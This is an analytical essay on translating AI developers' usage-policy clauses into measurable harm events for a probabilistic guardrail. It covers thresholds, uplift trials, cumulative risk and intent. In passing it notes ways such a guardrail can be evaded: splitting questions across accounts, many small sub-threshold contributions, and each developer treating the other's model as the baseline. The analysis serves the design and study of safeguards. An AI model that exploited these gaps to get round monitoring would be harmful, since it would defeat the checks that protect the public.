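The first event is close to Google's wording, the second to the acts on Anthropic's list, and the third to OpenAI's word "destruction". If the guardrail blocks any answer with a 5% or higher chance of harm, it blocks this answer under the first two definitions and releases it under the third. The predictor makes the same estimates about the same user each time.

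If a designer lowered the threshold for data loss to 3%, all three definitions would block the answer. But a 3% threshold for ransomware appearing in an answer could also block a lot of ordinary programming help, because backup and encryption tools use some of the same code. A designer who combines clauses from several policies therefore has to choose one point in this sequence for all of them or set a separate threshold for each event.

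## Clauses that name a result or a kind of content

Some clauses identify a specific point in the sequence from request to damage. A few name the damage itself, such as an injury or a failed water supply. Others name a kind of text or image in the model's answer, which comes at the start of the sequence. Both types are easier to turn into definite events than the other clauses in a usage policy, although a clause and its event still cover different cases.

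### Three clauses restated

Three clauses come closest to naming a physical result:

- Anthropic forbids users to "facilitate the destruction or disruption of critical infrastructure" and gives six examples, from power grids to medical devices.
- Meta forbids using Llama 4 for activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals".
- Anthropic sets conditions for connecting its models to equipment that can injure people. Anthropic announced these controls in October 2026.

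The table restates each clause as an outcome predicate for one invented setting, with the same six parts as the Burlington power cut example. The sizes and dates are again arbitrary.

| Part | Infrastructure: a water supply | Bodily harm: a building site | Equipment: a warehouse with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected party | Households that one named company supplies | Everybody who enters one named site | Everybody on the floor of one named warehouse |
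| Change of state | From having drinkable running water at the start of 1 March 2027 to having none | From unhurt on arrival to dead or in hospital with an injury from the site | From unhurt at the start of a shift to injured by contact with a robot |
| Size | At least 5,000 households at once, each for at least 24 hours in a row | One death, or one hospital stay of at least a night | One injury that needs more than first aid |
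| Time limit | The 24 hours end by 31 March 2027 | Injury by 31 March 2027, death or admission by 30 April | 31 December 2027 |
| Baseline | The model gives no answer | The contractor plans the work without the model | The robots stop or hold a safe state |
| Settlement | An outside auditor reads pressure records and laboratory tests on 30 April 2027 | An outside auditor reads hospital records and the site's accident book on 31 May 2027 | The insurer reads clinic records and camera footage on 31 January 2028 |

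The descriptions of the three events contain no contribution verb such as "facilitate". Instead, the guardrail threshold accounts for contribution by comparing the risk with and without the model's answer.

### Disruption of critical infrastructure

The water event still covers the central case of Anthropic's clause. If somebody uses an answer from Claude to shut down the pumps and 8,000 households lose water for two days, both the clause and the event apply. But the event is limited to one company, whereas the clause covers critical infrastructure everywhere, and widening the event creates problems for a relative threshold.

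Suppose H is a serious failure at one company, which would otherwise have a 0.1% chance of happening, and an answer adds a 1% chance. The probability of H rises to about 1.1%, and its log-odds rise by about 2.4. Now suppose H is a serious failure anywhere in the country, which has a 99% chance of happening in any given month. The same answer raises the probability to 99.01% and the log-odds by only 0.01. A system that withholds answers that raise the log-odds of H by 1 or more would withhold this answer under the first definition of H and release it under the second.

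The designer could raise the size limit until such failures are rare nationally, but that would exclude failures that affect only small towns. It is probably better to have the predictor estimate the probability of a separate event for each company and withhold the answer if any of these probabilities rises too far. Anthropic's six examples need separate events anyway, because they need different size limits. Five thousand households may be a sensible minimum for water, but the failure of a medical device such as an insulin pump can kill the one person who wears it.

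If guards catch an intruder at the pumping station, H is false, even if Claude supplied the plan. However, the guardrail has to allow or block the answer before anybody knows whether the attack will fail. If there is a 20% chance that somebody attacks and a 10% chance that the attack works, the plan adds about 2 percentage points to the probability of H. Attacks that end up failing therefore count in the forecast and are missing only from the records that the designer later uses to test the predictor. A hopeless plan adds almost nothing to the probability of H, so the system would answer, although Anthropic might still close the user's account.

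The time limit leaves out an attacker who installs malicious software on the company's controllers in March and triggers it in June. A one-year limit would include the attack but make ordinary failures more likely to count. The designer could instead add a second event, defined as unauthorised software running on a controller on 31 March. This would also cover part of another item in the same section of Anthropic's policy, on unauthorised access to critical systems, which can happen without disruption.

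Lawful work can also make H true. A company that drains a water main to replace it cuts off the same households as a saboteur would. In its heading, Anthropic tells users not to "compromise" infrastructure, which presumably leaves room for repairs. But in its rules on physical equipment, Anthropic reminds users that its general standards prohibit "actions related to weapons, critical infrastructure, violence, and surveillance". Read literally, this would bar a water company from letting Claude run a pump.

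### A risk of death or bodily harm

A user can violate Meta's clause even if nobody is hurt, because the clause covers activities that present a risk. In the restatement, the event H is the injury alone, and the guardrail threshold sets how much risk is too much. Meta gives no number, and almost every physical activity carries some risk, so the designer's threshold would decide most of what the clause forbids.

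A designer could instead write the risk into the statement, as in "this activity carries at least a 1% chance of injury". Bengio and colleagues (2026) point out that such a claim is definitely true or false if it is about the probability that follows from a fixed set of data and starting assumptions. But no accident record can settle whether it is true, so the statement is not an outcome predicate. When a drunk driver gets home safely, for example, nothing about the journey shows how large the risk was.

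Meta's list under this heading includes the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery", so a contractor who uses Llama 4 to plan a crane's lifts may violate the policy even if the job is routine. As with the Burlington operators, a relative threshold would allow the plan if it made the site safer, while a low absolute threshold would block it and nearly everything else the contractor might ask about the work.

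Most items on the list are fields of activity rather than injuries, such as espionage, nuclear industries and materials subject to US arms-export rules. A spy who copies documents may never injure anyone, so an injury event misses some of what Meta lists. If the designer extended the event beyond building sites, it would also cover many activities that Meta doesn't list, such as roofing, surgery and mountaineering. These all present a risk of bodily harm, but I doubt that Meta wants to ban questions about them.

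The extended event could not separate lawful from unlawful risks either. Suppose one user asks for a route up a cliff and another wants help with an assault, and each answer raises the chance of a hospital stay from 0.1% to 1%. The guardrail would treat the two requests alike. Counting only harm to people other than the user would exclude most of the climber's risk, but it would also exclude suicide and self-harm, which Meta lists under the same heading. The designer could write a separate event for suicide and self-harm, but then somebody would have to decide whether a fall was an accident.

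The building-site event leaves out a broken finger that a doctor treats the same day. It also leaves out slow harms, such as the cancer that dust from an old building can cause decades later. Eating disorders, another of Meta's items, can also damage the body over months or years. H is also false if a bomb fails to go off, although Meta's clause covers helping to plan the bombing.

### Equipment that can injure people

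Anthropic's rules on physical equipment apply when hardware acts on a model's output without human approval and can do things such as crush somebody, drive where people may be present, or give a patient a drug. Anthropic does not ban these uses but requires safeguards, including a qualified person who can stop the machine.

The equipment's capability is a circumstance element. An engineer can check it before anyone switches the machine on, so applying this part of the rules requires no forecast. A warehouse that lets Claude control a powerful robot arm without the required safeguards breaks the rules even if nobody is ever hurt and the event in the table never occurs.

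Anthropic's exemption for household devices is harder to apply. It covers devices that stay within the manufacturer's safety limits if "the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience". Read literally, this exempts very little, since someone could be seriously hurt by tripping over a robot vacuum cleaner at the top of the stairs. A designer would have to replace "worst possible" with a probability, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance of serious injury per year of use.

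The rules are more helpful on the baseline. Anthropic requires the equipment to "stop or hold a safe state" if it loses its connection to the company's services. This describes what happens when the model gives no answer, which is the baseline that a relative threshold needs and that usage policies rarely provide. The safe state depends on the machine. A forklift can usually stop, but a drug pump may have to keep running at a steady rate.

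A limit on the risk of the whole deployment matters especially here, because a robot may receive thousands of commands a day. If each command carries a one-in-a-million chance of injury, and the robot receives 2,000 commands per shift for 250 shifts a year, the chance of at least one injury in a year is 39%.

The warehouse event excludes near misses, which are the equivalent of failed attempts. If a robot stops ten centimetres from a worker's head, H is false. If the robots log their distance from people, the designer can define near misses as a second event. This would also provide much more data for testing the predictor than injuries do, because injuries are rare. The warehouse event also excludes bruises, which fall below the size limit, and harm to people outside the building. Anthropic's item on industrial processes, by contrast, includes "diffuse or indirect harms, such as food poisoning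 or defective products", which may reach customers long after the machine made the mistake.

Excluding lawful activity makes no sense here, because Anthropic wrote the rules for lawful work. But some lawful work changes the body on purpose. The rules cover surgical devices that cut into tissue, so a similar event defined for an operating theatre would occur in every successful operation unless the designer excluded the planned incisions.

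### Content events

A content event occurs when a forbidden kind of text, image or code appears in the model's output. Software or a person can check the finished answer before the system releases it, so nobody has to predict what the user will do next. One item in Anthropic's policy forbids users to depict sex acts or to request such material, so a user can violate it even if Claude refuses.

The remaining uncertainty is about how to classify the answer. Anthropic clearly defines a minor as anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction", but a person in a generated picture has no date of birth, so the checker has to judge age by how old the person looks and what any accompanying text says.

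A relative threshold does not work for events defined by an answer's content. If the system abstains, the chance that its answer contains forbidden content is 0, and the log-odds of 0 are minus infinity. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of forbidden content would be an infinite increase, so the system would withhold harmless answers such as a soup recipe. Designers need an absolute threshold for these events, or an ordinary safety filter.

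The clearest examples concern child sexual abuse material. OpenAI prohibits it "whether or not any portion is AI generated", and Anthropic's ban on sexualising minors extends to fiction and role-play. These rules apply even if the material shows no real child and nobody else will see it.

Developers have good reasons not to make this kind of rule depend on consequences. If the material shows a real child, making it can itself wrong that child. A developer can't track a picture after the user saves it, and by the time any further harm came to light, it would be too late to withhold the picture. Making or possessing such material is also a serious crime in many countries, whatever the person does with it.

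OpenAI once gave a different reason for banning adult content. In *OpenAI's API now available with no waitlist*, OpenAI (2021) explained that it was prohibiting types of content for which its system could not "reliably discern harmful from acceptable use". It intended to allow acceptable uses in some categories as the system improved. So the ban on adult content was a substitute for a judgement about harm that OpenAI could not yet make reliably. A good enough predictor of harm could replace a ban of this kind, but not the ban on child sexual abuse material, which applies whatever the predicted consequences. OpenAI's current list still prohibits sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content but, unlike Anthropic's policy, has no general ban on sexual content for adults.

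Context matters more for adult material. Anthropic's section on sexually explicit content includes no written exception for medicine, education or art. Read literally, it could forbid a diagram for medical students or a love scene in a serious novel. OpenAI's 2021 rule covered content "meant to arouse sexual excitement" and excluded sex education and wellness. That rule permits the diagram, but it requires the checker to decide what a passage is meant to do. Sometimes the answer makes its purpose obvious, as when a leaflet on contraception has a section on side effects. In other cases the same paragraph could appear in a textbook or on a pornographic website, and the checker can't tell its purpose from the text alone.

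Some other categories in the 2021 rules had a similar problem. OpenAI defined spam as "unsolicited bulk content", but a reader can't tell from a single message whether the recipient asked for it or how many other people received it. Whether a message is spam therefore depends only partly on its content.

Whether a restriction applies also depends on what the user asks the model to do with the content. Klyman notes that content restrictions generally apply to requests to generate the material, and that models will classify the same material if asked. A forum moderator can paste in a hateful post and ask whether it breaks the forum's rules. If the moderator then asks which sentence is the worst, a useful answer may quote it, which puts the forbidden text in the output. A designer needs an exception for quotation to avoid blocking moderators.

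### OpenAI's "outcomes-based approach"

In October 2022, OpenAI recorded its move to an "outcomes-based approach". The surrounding documents suggest that the company changed the timing of its application checks, and did not begin to define violations by what happened in the world.

Developers had previously needed OpenAI's permission to launch. Tingiris (2021) explains in *Exploring GPT-3* that OpenAI reviewed applications case by case, and that developers could find out whether it would allow theirs only by going through the review. On a form it later withdrew, OpenAI promised an approval, a rejection or a request for more information, typically within two business days.

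By early 2022 OpenAI had reason to doubt rules based on predicted misuse. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that its guidelines at first focused on risks such as political disinformation and malware, but that it then found people using GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of outputs to prevent long misleading articles, but a pilot study showed that the limits had little effect on policy violations. However, OpenAI reported that measuring its models' effect on society was even harder than classifying individual outputs, so measured harm would also have been a poor basis for rules.

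The October entry also announced that developers no longer had to wait for approval if they followed the policies. An undated registration form from OpenAI describes the same arrangement and requires applications to send an identifier for each end user. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *New Open AI App Review Process*, developers took the change to mean that they would assess themselves and launch at their own risk. One worried about spending months on an app and then learning they had misunderstood the rules. Nobody in the thread discussed what "outcomes" meant.

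TechCrunch's *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models* (March 2023) gives the best explanation of "outcomes". An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had replaced upfront vetting with "post-hoc detection", monitoring applications' traffic and investigating problems. So "outcomes" probably meant what an application did once it was running. An application could still violate the policy without harming anyone.

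Some rules did name results for a while. In February 2023, OpenAI published a list of 14 disallowed uses. One was activity with a "high risk" of physical harm, and another was activity with a "high risk" of economic harm. These two resemble a harm event with an absolute threshold, except that OpenAI gave no number for "high". Most of the others named an activity or a type of content, such as political campaigning or malware.

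OpenAI rewrote the list in January 2024. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), the clause on physical harm had previously listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and kept weapons as an example but not warfare. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes the new universal rules as the existing restrictions reworded, with added examples, which overlooks the removal of "military and warfare".

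An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp, and declined to say whether it covered all military use. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, replied that the old wording had clearly ruled out military work, while the new wording emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law. Khlaaf has a point, because if an army used ChatGPT to process purchase orders, the old ban applied whatever the orders were for. Under the new rule, somebody had to decide whether processing them harmed anyone. The new wording was closer to naming a result, but it was harder to apply because it didn't specify how large the harm had to be or how directly the user had to cause it.

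By October 2025, OpenAI's usage policy listed mostly activities under the heading "Protect people", and the current version keeps that format. OpenAI still monitors how people use its models, but its current policy also requires advance approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for services that give others direct access to its models.

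## Facilitating, promoting and developing: clauses about contribution to harm

Many clauses rely on contribution verbs such as "facilitate", "promote" and "develop" rather than naming a result or a kind of content. OpenAI, for example, forbids people to use its services to "cause, enable, facilitate, support, or encourage" the sexual abuse of anyone under 18. Unlike causing abuse, encouraging it doesn't require that any abuse take place.

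### Criminal liability without a completed crime

Criminal law also punishes steps towards a harm that never happens. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who means to commit a crime is guilty of an attempt after taking a "substantial step" towards it. Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt* explains that the step must strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose. Lying in wait for the victim can be enough. The core of conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime or to help with one, according to Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code sec. 5.03*. An accomplice is somebody who "aids or agrees or attempts to aid" another person's offence, in the Code's words, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Accomplice Liability*. If the other person never goes ahead, the Code treats the helper as guilty of an attempt.

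The Code's definitions of conspirators and accomplices both use the words "promoting or facilitating" to describe a person's purpose. Usage policies mostly apply these words to the conduct itself and leave out the purpose. A chemistry teacher whose lesson happens to help a poisoner is not an accomplice under the Code, but the lesson may well have "facilitated" the poisoning under a usage policy.

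A closer legal model is the United Kingdom's *Serious Crime Act 2007*, which makes it a crime to do something "capable of encouraging or assisting" an offence, even if nobody commits the offence. In one case in The National Archives, prosecutors charged two people with supplying chemicals as cutting agents, alleging that this could assist drug dealers. The prosecution must also prove that the defendant intended to help, or believed that somebody would commit the offence and that the act would help. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they acted reasonably. In deciding whether they did, the court considers how serious the offence was and what purpose they claim to have had.

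A bus timetable can help a burglar, so the law on accomplices relies mainly on the mental element to limit its reach. A designer who leaves purpose out of H must exclude the timetable some other way, most obviously by asking how much difference the help makes. That question matters less in the law. *Causation and Repentance* (2008), a law-review note, points out that nobody can be guilty of murder without causing a death, but that for an accomplice "causation is almost irrelevant".

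An Alabama case from the 1890s comes close to a test based on probability. A judge named Tally interfered with a telegram that would have warned a man named Ross about the people pursuing him, and they killed Ross. Justia's *State ex rel. Attorney General v. Tally, Judge* records the defence's argument that Tally's own telegram had nothing to do with the death. The court still found Tally complicit. According to the summary in PastPaperHero's *State ex rel. Martin v. Tally*, depriving Ross of a single chance of escape was enough, without proof that he would have taken it.

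### Four ways to word a ban on weapons

OpenAI bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" in one line, which covers conventional weapons as well as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. The ban isn't limited to particular circumstances, so read literally, it applies to a hunter who asks ChatGPT which rifle to buy.

Anthropic's section on weapons has six items. Anthropic forbids buying, selling or transferring ordinary weapons only if the user does it illegally or gets around the controls on it, so a hunter can ask Claude about rifles. But Anthropic forbids designing, producing, modifying or testing weapons even if the user is a licensed manufacturer. Other items cover targeting software and fitting weapons to drones. The last item forbids modifying biological or chemical agents to "adjust or optimize" properties such as their lethality. Weakening a germ for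 a vaccine also adjusts its lethality, so the item could rule out some medical research, which Anthropic almost certainly doesn't intend.

Meta's Llama 4 policy relies partly on American law. It lists materials and activities subject to the State Department's arms-export rules or to two statutes on biological and chemical weapons. When the government revises those rules, the clause changes without any edit by Meta. A separate item covers "guns and illegal weapons", and "illegal" doesn't seem to apply to the guns. The hunter's question would therefore violate the policy if hunting presents a risk of injury.

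Google's policy has no clause that names weapons. The closest items forbid content that facilitates violence, terrorism or illegal activity. A licensed company could probably use a Google model to design a new hunting rifle without violating any of them, but the same work would violate the other three policies.

A user can violate any of these clauses without anyone being hurt, so a designer who wants an outcome event has to choose which injury counts and how large it must be. California and New York have laws on catastrophic AI risks that set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, consider attacks meant to cause at least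 100 casualties. A shooting with one victim falls far below both thresholds, but all three developers that name weapons clearly mean to prevent it.

### Raising the probability of harm

The most natural way to restate a contribution verb is to say that an answer contributes to harm if it raises the probability of H. A relative threshold measures this increase, which Bengio and colleagues (2026) call the marginal contribution of releasing an answer.

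Suppose somebody asks a model for help with modifying a weapon. H is the event that, within the next twelve months, this user wounds another person with a weapon badly enough for an overnight hospital stay. With invented numbers, the probability of H is 1.0 in 10,000 if the model abstains and 1.5 in 10,000 if it answers. An absolute threshold of 1% lets the answer through easily, since 1.5 in 10,000 is only 0.015%. A relative threshold of 0.1 blocks it, because the rise in log-odds is about four times as large:

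ln(0.00015/0.99985) − ln(0.0001/0.9999) ≈ 0.41

Suppose a million users ask similar questions and the same two probabilities apply to each of them. H is a separate event for each user, so the expected number of woundings is 100 if the model abstains and 150 if it answers. The absolute threshold therefore allows about 50 additional woundings. The relative threshold prevents them, but the model refuses 20,000 people for every wounding prevented. Neither threshold accounts for the value of the answers to everybody else.

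A relative threshold doesn't track the number of victims either. A limit of 0.1 lets the odds of H rise by about 10.5%. A million answers just below that limit add about 10 expected woundings if each user starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of H, but more than 9,000 if each starts with a 10% chance. The same limit also blocks an answer that doubles a risk of one in a billion, although a million of those answers would add only 0.001.

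Anterola and colleagues measure misuse by expected harm instead. They multiply the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same product for a world without the AI. Without the model's help, perhaps 1,000 of the million users in the example would try to wound somebody and 10% of them would succeed, which gives 100 woundings. With its help, 1,200 would try and 12.5% would succeed, which gives 150.

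This formula is useful for contribution verbs because they tend to affect different parts of it. Promoting violence mainly increases the number of attempts, facilitating it raises the chance of success, and developing a deadlier weapon increases the harm per success.

Even so, an answer can violate a policy without raising the probability of H. If a user asks for help with a bomb and the model's instructions contain a mistake that makes the bomb fail, the answer may even lower the probability. But the bus timetable raises the probability of a burglary if the burglar needs it, although no clause forbids timetables. A predictor would normally allow the timetable because few people who ask for one are burglars.

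### Information that is available elsewhere

If a search engine would give the user the same information, the model's answer seems to contribute nothing. Under the probability-raising test, a relative threshold would permit the answer, because the user's chance of causing H is nearly the same with or without it. The weapons clauses make no such exception, so a user can violate them by asking for information that is available in public libraries.

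However, the designer has to decide what counts as available. Gupta and colleagues compare a model with public tools such as ordinary web search. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that similarly counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, according to Anterola and colleagues. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared Beam with another AI model, Kimi K3, at helping novices plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result, and the report concludes only that neither model gave novices material help.

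If two developers each use the other's model as the baseline, both can miss harm that their models cause together. Suppose the risk that a user wounds someone is 1.0 in 10,000 with a search engine and 1.5 in 10,000 with either of two AI models. Each developer treats the other's model as available and finds that its own adds no risk. Both models answer, a million users cause 50 more woundings than they would have with a search engine, and neither developer counts any of them. Similarly, in the case of the two sharpshooters, the soldier would have died even if one of them had held fire.

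A guardrail that compares answering with abstaining has the same problem, because a user can go to the other model if one refuses. The designer could instead compare answering with a world in which the user has no AI, but then the guardrail would refuse some people even when refusing protects nobody. That is hard to justify to a user with a legitimate reason for asking. For the most serious weapons, this stricter baseline is probably still better, since every developer would reach the same verdict and they could all refuse together.

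### Measuring what a model adds

Researchers usually call the increase in a person's ability "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using the word as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows why this caution is reasonable. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of biology tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI models, and 77 to use the internet plus leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. These numbers are too small to show a difference in either direction.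 When Hong and colleagues later pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

If a rare H became more likely by the same factor, its log-odds would rise by about 0.35, with an interval from -0.30 to 0.96. A threshold of 0.1 is well inside that interval, so even a trial with 153 people and eight weeks of work could not show whether a guardrail should have blocked the help. The models tested are also now well out of date.

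Other studies give much larger figures. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but on computer-based problems that required no laboratory skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing estimates from such different kinds of study and notes that the gain depends on the user. A state laboratory may gain less in relative terms than a beginner because it is already capable, but a modest improvement there could matter more. A predictor therefore can't apply one figure for a model's contribution to every user.

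The type of help matters too. Gupta and colleagues separately measure how much a model helps people write a plan from scratch and how much it helps them improve an existing one. Anthropic's list includes both "design" and "modify", and a model could be good at only one of these.

### Small contributions that add up

Contributions can also accumulate within a single conversation. Suppose a user asks ten questions about a weapon, and each answer raises the log-odds of H by 0.09. Each increase is below a threshold of 0.1, but together they raise the log-odds by 0.9, which takes the probability from 1.0 to about 2.5 in 10,000. Giving the predictor the conversation history doesn't solve this, because at the tenth question both estimates include the first nine answers, so their effect cancels out.

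The designer can instead keep a running total for each user and compare it with what the total would have been if the model had never answered. A user could avoid this by spreading the questions over several accounts. Anthropic forbids coordinating malicious activity across accounts, but a predictor that uses data from only one account at a time will not detect it.

Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget for the deployment among the answers, through either a fixed limit per answer or a running account. They leave more flexible schemes to future work. In the weapon example, a designer might accept five additional woundings among the million users. Each answer could then add at most 0.05 in 10,000 to the probability of a wounding, a rise in log-odds of about 0.05. If the number of users doubled, the limit would have to fall by about half, so the model might refuse a question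 that it had answered when the service had fewer users. Under usage policies, by contrast, whether a user has committed a violation doesn't depend on how many other people ask.

### Harms too rare to check

A predictor is well calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 1.5 in 10,000 happen about that often. To check this, a researcher would need complete hospital records for nearly 800,000 users who get answers and as many whom the model refuses. That sample would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1.0 and 1.5 in 10,000 at the usual 5% significance level.

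There are almost no past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The median rose to 0.7% when the forecasters were asked to imagine that a future trial had found a fivefold uplift. They agree that uplift matters, but an absolute threshold of 0.5% would block everything under some of their forecasts and nothing under others.

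One reply is to test the predictor on the steps that lead to the harm, which are more common than the harm itself. Anterola and colleagues do something similar for cyberattacks by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. An attack with four stages, each with a 10% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, works 1 time in 10,000. But if the true chance at each stage is 12%, the attack works about 2.1 times in 10,000, so small errors at each stage can outweigh the effect of the answer. A relative threshold helps if the errors affect both estimates equally, but not if the predictor misjudges what the answer changes, as people often do. Before Hong and colleagues had their results, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' study expected 27% of the people with AI to finish the core tasks.

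The 2026 guardrail can also miss increases in the risk of rare events. To keep log-odds finite, Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a small floor with the floor itself. If the floor is 1 in 1,000, then 1.0 and 1.5 in 10,000 both become 1 in 1,000, and the guardrail registers no increase. The designer has to set the floor below the rarest risk that matters. The floor also makes the increases for content events finite when they would otherwise be infinite, but their size then depends on where the floor is.

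### "Promote" and "glorify"

Anthropic forbids users to "promote, trivialize, or glorify" graphic violence, and to promote or "glamorize" suicide and self-harm. OpenAI similarly forbids promoting suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. The harm these clauses are meant to prevent may be spread over a large audience. If 100,000 people read a poem that glorifies a massacre, and each becomes one in a billion more likely to attack somebody, the poem adds 0.0001 expected attacks. Nobody could show from records that the poem had any effect, and nobody knows whether the true figure is ten times larger or zero.

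A population-wide event, such as a rise in a country's hospital admissions for self-harm, would be easy to observe, but one answer changes its probability so little that a relative threshold would release almost every answer. The designer could add up the expected effects of all such answers, but the total would depend on guesses about individual readers that no available data can correct.

The probability-raising test works better when the audience is one person. If a chatbot tells a user who is already at risk that starving is admirable, H can be that user's admission to hospital with an eating disorder within 90 days. A predictor can compare the probability of H with and without the chatbot's answer, and hospital records can show whether H happened.

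For material meant for the public, it is more practical to define promotion by the text's content and have a checker decide whether the text glorifies violence. This approach does not estimate how much harm the text does. It also requires the checker to distinguish a poem that glorifies a massacre from one that mourns it in the killer's voice.

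## Intent and purpose

Two such poems may differ mainly in the poet's intent, and several clauses in the usage policies refer directly to the user's intent.

Google words its intent requirements most consistently. Four of its five misinformation items end with "in order to deceive". They cover impersonating somebody without saying so, misleading claims of expertise, misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices, and passing off AI output as entirely human work. The fifth, on frauds and scams, doesn't need the phrase because a false statement is only fraud if it is meant to deceive.

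In its Llama 4 policy, Meta lists six items under the heading "Intentionally deceive or mislead others", including defamation, spam and fake reviews. Elsewhere in the policy, it forbids users to "intentionally circumvent" safety measures and to produce content "intended to incite" violence.

Anthropic forbids users from developing or supporting a product that uses or facilitates "deceptive techniques with the intent of causing emotional harm". It is unclear whose intent counts. If a company sells a general tool for making fake profiles, and a customer uses it to torment a former partner, the customer may be the only one with that intent. Anthropic uses less formal words for purpose in other clauses, such as those against unmasking anonymous people "in order to" harass them and spreading conspiratorial narratives "meant to" target a group.

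### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

Criminal statutes once used many words for a defendant's mental state, and the Model Penal Code tried to reduce their number. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, section 2.02 urges legislatures to replace terms like "maliciously", which have no fixed meaning, with four defined levels of culpability. New Jersey Revised Statutes' *General requirements of culpability* (2022) defines purpose almost as the Code does. The word "malicious" in OpenAI's reference to "malicious" cyber activity also has no fixed meaning.

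The table applies the four levels to an invented dating app on which AI characters pose as real people. Some users are badly distressed when they find out.

| Level | What the Code requires for a result | The app's founders |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | They want users to suffer |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | They only want subscriptions, but they know that some users will be distressed |
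| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from law-abiding conduct | They read warnings about distress and launch anyway |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, and failing to notice it is a gross departure from reasonable care | They never think about it |

The users may suffer equally in all four cases. In the American Law Institute's Code, "with intent" means purposely. On that reading, Anthropic's clause is very narrow, because it covers only founders who want users to suffer, and few founders want that. Anthropic's other rules would still forbid the app, because they prohibit fake personas that convince people they are talking to a human.

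The Code also requires at least recklessness by default when an offence doesn't mention a mental state. Usage policies have no such default, so a designer who turns Google's item on spam into an event must decide whether it covers a shop owner who mistakenly believes that everyone on a mailing list signed up for it.

Under the Code, a purpose can be conditional. Suppose someone has a model write a fake resignation statement in a mayor's name, planning to publish it only if the mayor wins re-election. That person already has the purpose of deceiving voters, even if the mayor has only a 5% chance of winning and the statement therefore has at most a 5% chance of deceiving anyone.

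### One action under several descriptions

The philosopher Anscombe (1957) argued in *Intention* that an action is intentional only under some of the descriptions that are true of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* illustrates this with a man working a pump. He moves his arm up and down, pumps water, clicks out a steady rhythm and casts a funny shadow on a rock. He may be intentionally pumping water but not intentionally casting the shadow. If somebody asks why he is making the shadow, he can reply that he didn't know he was.

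Suppose a satirist and a political opponent of the mayor each publish a fake resignation statement in the mayor's style, and both mislead some readers. Asked why they are misleading people, the satirist may honestly answer, "I didn't know I was." The opponent would give an aim, such as scaring off the mayor's donors. Google's phrase "in order to deceive" fits only the opponent. It refers to what another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the intention with which someone acts, as opposed to merely doing something intentionally.

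Anscombe also denied that people can change what they intend by telling themselves they have a different aim. If a government kills civilians to make an enemy surrender, the killing is its means, so it intends the deaths even if its leaders think only about peace. Likewise, the mayor's opponent intends the deception even if the real goal is to cut off donations. By contrast, a doctor who gives a dying patient a painkiller that will also shorten the patient's life foresees the earlier death but needn't intend it, because it is neither the goal nor the means. Similarly, a satirist who realises that a few readers will miss the joke might, under the Code, deceive those readers knowingly but would not do so purposely.

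### Why no outcome event matches these clauses

Suppose the satirist and the opponent publish exactly the same statement, without a label, on two similar websites. On each site 200 readers believe it for an hour, and nothing else happens. The case against defining Google's clause by outcomes is then short:

1. Google forbids impersonation without disclosure only if the user does it in order to deceive.
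2. The satirist and the opponent do the same thing with the same results, but only the opponent does it in order to deceive.
3. An observer applies an outcome predicate without knowing anyone's purpose, so it is either true in both cases or false in both.
4. Therefore no outcome predicate is true of exactly the cases that the clause forbids.

Adding more kinds of evidence to the event makes mismatches rarer but doesn't eliminate them. A critic would probably dispute that the results are the same, since the opponent may have described the plan in a diary or a message to a friend. An observer can check whether such a record exists, so a designer could make it part of the event. But an opponent who writes nothing down violates the clause just as much, and one pair of cases that leave the same traces is enough for the argument.

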